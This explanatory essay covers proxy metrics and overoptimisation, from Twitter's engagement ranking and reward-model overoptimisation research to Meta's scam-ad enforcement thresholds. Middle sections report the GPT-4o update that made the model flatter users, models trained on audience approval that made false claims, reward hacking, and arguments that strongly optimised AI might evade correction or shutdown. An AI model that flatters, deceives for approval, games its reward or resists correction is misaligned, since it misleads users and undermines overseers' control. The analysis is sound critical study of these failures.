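### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

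Need is hard to measure, but people broadly agree on what it means. It is less clear what a social media feed should aim for. In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting how users would engage with them, such as whether they would reply, repost or stay on a post for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

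Over two weeks in February 2023, the study recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they answered whether they wanted to see posts like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. They also answered questions specific to political posts. Because the second set contained only posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow, the study could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice.

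In a preprint, Milli and colleagues (2023) found that posts in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

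Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. This is evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ, but only for political posts. They reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed, but also more happiness. The study took snapshots of ten posts at a time from people who do paid online surveys, so it can't show how months of ranking affect a typical user.

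Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with what users already believed. Survey answers are also a proxy, and people may describe the taste they would like to have rather than the taste they have. Engagement has the opposite weakness, because someone may reply angrily to a post they never wanted to see.

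Later evidence from X fits that explanation. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used software to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those common in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

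Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to did so much less, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who argue with posts they dislike may be causing the algorithm to show them more of those posts. The study did not test this causally, and its evidence on replies is thin. It analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If the 6.8% share of engagement it reports for replies applies to this sample, it included only about 65 replies.

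## Optimisation pressure and its effects on AI systems

In the recommender with four attributes, the company caused harm only after it had pushed the metric past a certain point. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of a metric. For example, picking the most-clicked headline from a thousand applies more pressure than picking it from two. AI language models are well suited to studying this pressure because researchers can increase it by known amounts and repeat the experiment.

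### Measuring the pressure

If someone asks a chatbot the same question 16 times, it will usually give 16 different answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer generates n answers, scores each with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

The usual measure of optimisation pressure is how far selection moves the system from where it began. Let π₀(y) be the chance that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the chance after selection. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the system gives after selection, and it is zero if selection changes nothing.

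For best-of-n, imagine ranking every possible answer by its score, with u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls near u with n × u^(n−1) times that likelihood, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the pressure is about 1.8, so a chosen answer is typically about six times (e^1.8) as likely as it was before selection. For n = 1,000, the pressure is only 5.9, because it grows with the logarithm of n.

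*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model picks each half the time. The best of 16 is then almost always right, and the true divergence is about 0.69 (ln 2), which it can't exceed however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the n answers rarely repeat, as with long pieces of text.

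Small selections add up quickly when measured by KL divergence. Picking the better of two options moves a system by up to 0.19. A company that does this for 200 unrelated features moves it by up to 39. To match that with a single choice, the company would have to pick the best of more than 10^17 versions. But the total doesn't measure how much good or harm the choices did. Switching a model to British spelling would also move it away from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, training a model on its scores moved it much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore much more useful for comparing amounts of pressure within one method than for comparing methods.

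### How quality rises and then falls

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, gave the first careful measurements of *overoptimisation*, or optimising a proxy past the point where the goal begins to worsen. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. Finally, they chose the best of n answers by a proxy's score and checked the gold score of the chosen answer.

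With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The square root has a simple explanation. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, no selection can raise the average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show. For n = 16 the limit is 1.9, and a perfect metric would gain about 1.8. A perfect metric would therefore produce something close to a straight line in d. The βd² term is the cost of the proxy's errors, and it grows faster than the gain.

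The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first 16 answers provide 90% of the greatest possible gain. Someone watching only the proxy's score would see it rise in every row of the table.

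Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The true reward again rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies, and those trained on more comparisons, were more robust to optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

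Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because they lead to the benign case from the previous section. The researchers attribute it mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since strong selection finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used no human judges. The gold model could make the same errors as the proxies, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

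### What researchers have measured since

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the curve for reinforcement learning fitted them too. But the judge was again a language model, GPT-4.

The true reward under best-of-n need not rise and then fall as n grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, it changes direction at most once, so it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a flawed proxy that does no damage. A reward model that scores every answer exactly two points too high still ranks them correctly, so picking the top one is always right.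 The danger comes from errors that are larger for the kinds of answer that selection favours.

Mathematics problems avoid the need for a gold model because each has a known answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. On school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 solutions. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model had done better than two others of similar size, so the researchers had not simply picked a bad one. They tested only one small language model, and a stronger reward model might delay the decline.

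Reinforcement learning can do damage much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an automatic score. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its score improved while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. The drop amounts to only 14 questions, but a larger test confirmed it. Of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who didn't know the right answers might well have thought they had improved.

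More data allows more optimisation pressure but adds little gain. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the greatest achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. Their theory also implies that a developer who doubles the data can safely choose from about twice as many answers. The exact formula is less certain, because ln M fitted some of the results just as well and the study used a large reward model in place of people.

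### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for some 500 million weekly users. A metric based on users' approval had helped to make the new version *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

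Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.5 points higher on approval. Each of three changes adds 0.25 to the weight of approval, which starts at zero. One change gives the flattering answer 0.125 extra points and two give it 0.25, so the honest answer still wins. All three give it 0.375, and the flattering answer wins. No test of a single change would find any damage, however many users it included, whereas a large enough test could have found the small damage done by each of the fifty launches in the earlier example.

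The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short test of extra ads would have misled Pandora in a similar way.

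These posts are unusually frank, but they are a company's account of its own error, written within a week. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot check how much the combination of changes mattered compared with the thumbs-up signal alone. The quick reversal shows that people can notice and correct an overoptimised system within days, but they noticed because the change was large and sudden. An assistant that became slightly more flattering with each of twenty updates might never have caused an outcry.

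### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford study, tested what happens when developers train models on approval alone. It used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a political candidate and posting about a news story. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who explained their reactions and voted for one message. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

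The trained models were tested on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked their outputs for deceptive or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. "Deceptive" means misdescribing the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
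|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In a sales pitch written after training, a model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more in social media posts. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

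The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and method. The "increase in sales" also means only that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of its contests instead of 50%.

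Many of the changes are also small in absolute terms. If each percentage is based on one message per item, Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57. Harmful content still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, so a general tendency is plausible, but the evidence for its size is weak.

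Researchers can use simulated audiences to study what a training method selects for, and can repeat an election as often as they like. But these simulations don't measure how much deception would succeed in the real world, where buyers return bad products, opponents check claims and regulators fine sellers. In one test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as in the simulation. Nobody in that test had to spend money, and El and Zou did not repeat it for elections or social media. They also did not establish that the false claims caused the wins. Training may have favoured a livelier style, with more false claims as a side effect.

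Flattery and false claims may have a common source. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats agreeing with users, padding answers and inventing reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between a model's score and its real quality. Approval is an especially risky metric because the people who give it often can't tell whether they have been misled.

### From failing metrics to loss of control

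Some researchers think that the same process could eventually leave people with little control over their own societies. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made this argument in "What failure looks like" (2019). He expected machine learning to be very good at improving what people can measure, such as by lowering reported crime or raising stated satisfaction, but less good at preventing crime or helping people live well. At first, the measurements and the actual outcomes would improve together. Later, systems would get better at influencing the measurements, including people's judgements, until human reasoning could no longer correct the systems. Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well.

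Two later works put more weight on institutions. In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an *accumulative* one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, the incentive to serve people would weaken, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

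All these arguments depend on metrics drifting away from goals faster than people can correct them. The GPT-4o episode is evidence against this, at least for faults that users can see. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is too strong as a general claim, since Gao and colleagues predicted how the true reward would fall at pressures they had not yet tried. But they could do so only because they had a gold score. No such score exists for a goal such as an informed public, so the reply is much more convincing there. Holdouts that measured users' knowledge or well-being over several years would provide better evidence than either side has now.

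Kasirzadeh's argument also requires separate harms to reinforce each other. Societies have absorbed many technological shocks, and a critic can object that no historical record could disprove a tipping point that nobody can specify beforehand. The claim would become testable if researchers tracked how long institutions take to recover from similar incidents. Longer recoveries after each cyberattack or wave of disinformation would suggest that society was becoming less able to absorb shocks, while steady or shorter recoveries would count against the claim.

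Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample to the premise about dependence on human work. They do little paid work and democratic governments spend heavily on them, but they vote, and many have relatives who work and pay taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because they need less from their citizens. Many of them are unresponsive, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, is an exception. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of that dependence, though it doesn't show that they usually would. If wages came to supply a much smaller share of tax revenue, researchers could check whether public policy also became less responsive to voters.

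Finally, something has to stop people from reversing course. Kulveit and colleagues think it is mainly competition, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Maier and colleagues point to the AI systems themselves. They expect strong optimisation to favour systems that resist control, because almost any objective is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or restricts it, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether this is inevitable.

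The experiments on overoptimisation give some support to the doubters. Under too much optimisation pressure, the mathematics system gave more wrong answers and the legal model lost much of its accuracy. Such failures make a system less useful, which gives a business strong reason to fix or abandon it. Loss of control would require a different failure, in which a system remains highly capable while pursuing the wrong thing. Mathematical results about proxies cannot settle whether this will happen. Developers could get more direct evidence by testing whether more capable models become more likely to evade correction as they are trained harder.

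## What an acceptable-loss threshold is and how one is set

An *acceptable-loss threshold* is the amount of error, harm or cost that the operator of a large automated system has decided to tolerate. Operators have to make this decision because they can't prevent every error. People use the term for four different things, and the travel insurer could set each one separately.

| Kind of threshold | What the operator sets | Example at the insurer |
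|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | The probability above which the system acts on a case | Withhold payment if the chance of fraud is above 80% |
| Tolerated error rate | The share of cases that may go wrong | Wrongly delay no more than 1 claim in 1,000 |
| Cap on the cost of protection | The most that preventing harm may cost | Spend no more than $2 million a year on rechecking delayed claims |
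| Criterion for tolerable risk | The point at which a risk to people needs no further reduction | Make it less likely that a sick traveller is stranded abroad, until the next step costs far more than it is worth |

### Error budgets, cost caps and tolerable risks

The error rate depends on the distribution of scores as well as the decision threshold. If the insurer withholds payment on claims that score above 80%, the share of honest people among those it delays depends on how many flagged claims score 81% and how many score 99%.

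Google's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, set a tolerated error rate directly. They call it an *error budget* and describe it in the company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, its budget is the other 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. While any budget remains, developers can keep launching changes, any of which might break something. Once they have used it up, they stop until the service is back within its target. The engineers think aiming for 100% would be a mistake, because users can't tell a perfect service from one that fails less often than their own internet connection.

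An error budget counts the failures from all launches together, so it can catch accumulated losses that tests of single changes miss. But it treats all failures alike. At the insurer, a budget of 0.1% would allow 3,000 wrongful delays a year, whether each claimant lost an hour or a month's rent.

A cap on the cost of protection is easier to enforce, because a company usually knows what it has spent. The company can also set the cap without estimating the harm.

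Safety regulators usually start from the risk to one person. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to be worth regulating. For traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in food, the US Food and Drug Administration uses a lifetime risk of one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances. It regards a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, employers must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. These limits apply to each person's risk, not to aggregate harm, so a yearly risk of one in a million could still mean about 500 deaths a year in a population of 500 million.

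Government agencies use the *value of a statistical life* to compare the cost of a precaution with the deaths it prevents. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $13 million, close to the $13.2 million that the US Department of Transportation used for 2023. By that standard, a crash barrier that prevents one expected death is worth building for $5 million but not for $50 million. The figure measures what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person's life, since hardly anyone would accept $13 million to die. It also depends on what people can afford, which is one reason US agencies generally apply the same value to rich and poor.

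### The formula for a decision threshold

Suppose a platform has to decide whether to ban an advertiser who has a probability p of being a fraudster. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (banning an honest advertiser) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (leaving a fraudulent one). If the platform bans the advertiser, the expected cost is the chance that the advertiser is honest times the cost of that mistake, or (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. A ban is worth it when

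(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful ban is as bad as a missed fraudster, the platform should ban anyone who is more than 50% likely to be a fraudster. If a wrongful ban costs $1,000 and a missed fraudster costs $4,000, the threshold should be 20%. A threshold of 95% is correct only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

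If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudsters, about 900 of them are. A platform that bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% certain they are fraudsters would ban none of them, which protects about 100 honest advertisers but lets about 900 fraudsters keep advertising.

### Other reasons for a high bar

A platform could have a 95% bar without valuing honest advertisers that highly, because the formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. A fraud model may be badly *calibrated*, so that fewer than 95% of the advertisers it scores at 95% are really fraudsters. This can happen if engineers train the model on a sample in which half the advertisers are fraudsters, when only a tenth of the platform's advertisers are. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in the sample. On the platform, honest advertisers outnumber fraudsters by nine to one, so the same score means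 odds of only 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. If nobody corrected the scores, the platform would in effect be treating a wrongful ban as only about twice as bad as a missed fraud.

A ban may also prevent less harm than the formula assumes. If fraudsters soon return under new names, so that each ban prevents only a fifth of the harm, a 95% bar implies that a wrongful ban is 3.8 times as bad as a missed fraudster.

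A third option also changes the calculation. Suppose a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster each cost $1,000, but the platform can charge suspects more for their ads instead of banning them. The higher price costs an honest advertiser $100 and prevents 95% of the harm from a fraudulent one, leaving $50. If p is the probability that a suspect is fraudulent, a ban is better only when 900 × (1 − p) < 50 × p, or when p exceeds about 95%. If the higher price prevented only half the harm, a ban would be better when p exceeded about 64%.

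### Meta's rules for suspected fraudsters

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has banned advertisers for fraud only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing it. The figure comes from Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, a November 2025 investigation based on internal company documents. Likely fraudsters below the threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction, through what staff called "penalty bids". For example, if an auction counted only 80 cents of each dollar a suspect bid, the suspect would have to bid more than $6.25 to beat a rival's $5.

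In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that users were shown "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. That is a little under five times a day for each of Meta's more than three billion users. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year. In a broader projection that included illegal gambling and banned goods, the total was 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

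Meta also had rates that it tolerated. Executives aimed to cut the 10.1% share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. In 2023, staff estimated that each week users were filing about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. They hoped to lower that rate to 75%.

Finally, in the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

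### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later found the true share to be lower. He declined to give the new figure. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said Meta had made the estimates to check its planned spending on fraud prevention, and had then gone ahead with that spending. He said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

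Meta argues more broadly that fraud is bad for its own business because it undermines trust in the advertising that pays for its services. In *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026), a Polish statement on scam protection that makes this argument, Meta accuses its critics of relying on unreliable Reuters articles and of focusing on its research into the problem while ignoring what it did afterwards. It says the rate at which users in Poland reported scam ads fell by 83% between July 2024 and June 2026. Meta also aims to get 90% of its worldwide ad revenue from advertisers with verified identities by the end of 2026, up from 70% in 2025.

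Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads worldwide in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These numbers cover only the ads Meta caught, so we can't tell from them how many it missed. The fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, although people may also stop reporting scams when nobody responds. An independent check of a random sample of ads would be more convincing than either the removal numbers or the fall in reports.

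### Whose costs enter the formula

Reuters did not report how Meta chose 95%, so the ratio of 19 to 1 is an inference that assumes the scores were accurate and a ban was the only remedy. But a company could easily arrive at such a threshold by considering only its own finances.

In an invented example, every advertiser spends $1,000 on a platform. Banning an honest advertiser costs the platform that $1,000. Leaving a fraudster on the platform brings in $1,000 but costs $1,050 in fines and lost trust, a net cost of $50. The next two rows of the table also include the $1,000 of profit that an honest advertiser loses when banned, and the losses of a fraudster's victims, which differ between the two rows.

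| Costs counted | Wrongful ban | Missed fraudster | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's only | $1,000 | $50 | 95% |
| Everyone's, if victims lose $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,050 | 66% |
| Everyone's, if victims lose $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,050 | 28% |

Nobody knows exactly how much victims lose, but it is probably more than fraudsters spend on ads, because fraudsters expect to make a profit. On that reasoning, the high-risk ads that earned Meta $7 billion a year probably cost its users more than that.

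If fines and lost trust came to less than $1,000 in the example, the platform would lose money by banning a known fraudster. Meta's staff made a similar comparison. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In November 2024 they concluded that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. Meta must have been counting something besides fines, since comparing only fines with revenue would have given it no reason to ban anyone.

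Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers. Reuters found that a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders stayed on the platform with more than 500 strikes. Banning an honest big spender does more harm than banning an honest small one, but a fraudulent big spender also reaches more victims. If both harms grow at the same rate, the threshold should stay the same. Big advertisers run more ads and so collect more mistaken strikes, which could justify a higher strike limit, but not an exemption for accounts that are probably fraudulent.

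The calculation left out some harms entirely. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. A system that enforced the rules perfectly would still leave those ads up, and they would not be recorded as false negatives.

### How a cap differs from a weighing of harms

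The manager who announced the 0.15% cap told staff that it covered lost revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ads that Meta had blocked by mistake. A cap meant to protect honest advertisers, which is a good reason to limit enforcement, would count only the benign ads. By counting both, Meta treated revenue lost from fraudsters as the same kind of loss as revenue lost from honest businesses.

A cap also doesn't account for how much harm each measure prevents. Suppose two measures each cost a platform $100 million, and one saves users $1 billion and the other $800 million. Both are worth adopting, but a platform with a $135 million cap can adopt only one. The same cap would allow a $100 million measure that saved users only $20 million. A cap makes budgets predictable and keeps an overzealous team from blocking too many customers. But to know whether it is doing enough, a company has to estimate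 how much users lose.

Meta's $135 million cap may have been less strict than it looks, because when a platform removes an ad, another advertiser usually takes the space. If the replacements paid 95% as much, the team could have removed $2.7 billion of prohibited ads before losing $135 million. That is 3% of half-year revenue, roughly the size of the cut Meta was aiming for in 2025. Without replacements, the team could have removed only $135 million of prohibited ads, or about 1.5% of the half-year income from them if they still brought in 10.1% of revenue. Reuters did not report whether Meta counted replacement revenue.

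The company's record in China, described in two more Reuters investigations in December 2025, is stronger evidence that revenue limited its efforts. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese ad revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% within six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. In May 2025, staff considered punishing Chinese partners whose accounts were responsible for much of $28 million in prohibited ads run in one month, but decided against it because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

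Verifying every advertiser's identity is a useful example of what a proper weighing would involve. Meta estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. In its own tests, verification cut scam ads by as much as 29%. At that rate, users would have to be losing about $27 billion a year through scam ads for the savings to match the lost revenue. But much of that revenue would come from fraudsters, whose lost business most people would not count as a harm. If none of the lost revenue counted, the savings would cover the $2 billion within a year as long as users were losing about $7 billion. The break-even figure lies somewhere in between, because some honest advertisers would also leave rather than verify themselves. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said other tools did more.

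### Lawsuits and regulation since the reports

The first Reuters report led two US senators to call for investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, and the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in April 2026 that cites both the 95% bar and the 0.15% cap (Lennett, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*, 2026). Santa Clara County in California sued in May, accusing Meta of deliberately preserving scams above a certain profit margin (The Stanford Daily, *A battle worth fighting*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

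Meta denies the claims. According to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*, the company told the news site Governing that Rhode Island's attorney general had refused to discuss Meta's protections and had hired an outside law firm to "concoct a lawsuit". The complaints against Meta draw heavily on the Reuters reports, so they do not independently confirm them.

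American plaintiffs also have to get past Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss investors' case against Meta on that ground because they alleged that its AI tools had written parts of the fraudulent ads. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the court soon dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law overrode the investors' claims. A judge dismissed two similar suits over nearly $30 million in losses for the same reason, at least for now, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

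On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission said that Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but that the risk had stayed largely the same (Help Net Security, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026). Stone replied, "We flat out reject this". If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* gives Meta's 2025 revenue as more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine is over $12 billion, far above the $1 billion that staff had expected, though any actual fine could be much smaller.

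The threat of fines in Taiwan has already changed Meta's calculation. According to Reuters reports republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff wrote that Taiwanese regulators had threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers there. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads then fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. The government had also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting site, so verification may not account for the whole drop.

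A fine of that size could easily make a platform too cautious if it couldn't check who its advertisers were. If turning away an honest advertiser costs $1,000 and missing a fraudster costs $180,000, then under the formula the platform should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.6% chance of being a fraudster. Verification gave Meta a way to avoid the fines without refusing nearly everyone.

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries, and when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its systems showed those ads more often elsewhere. Staff noted in March 2025 that the revenue had shifted to other countries and that the harm would too.

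## Tolerated errors in public benefits and health insurance

Meta's staff had at least estimated how many scam ads the company was leaving up. Agencies and insurers that refuse payments or demand them back often have no comparable estimate of how many people they wrongly turn down. They know how much money they have saved and how many people have won appeals, but both numbers make errors look rarer than they are.

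### What savings and appeals leave out

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year, and 20,000 of those refusals are wrong. If 1% of the wrongly refused people appeal, and all of them win, the agency records 200 errors. That is 0.2% of its refusals, when the true error rate is 20%.

The recorded error rate is e × a × w, where e is the true error rate, a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and w is the share of those who win. If the agency makes its appeal form harder to find and half as many people use it, the recorded rate drops to 0.1% even though the agency's decisions are no more accurate.

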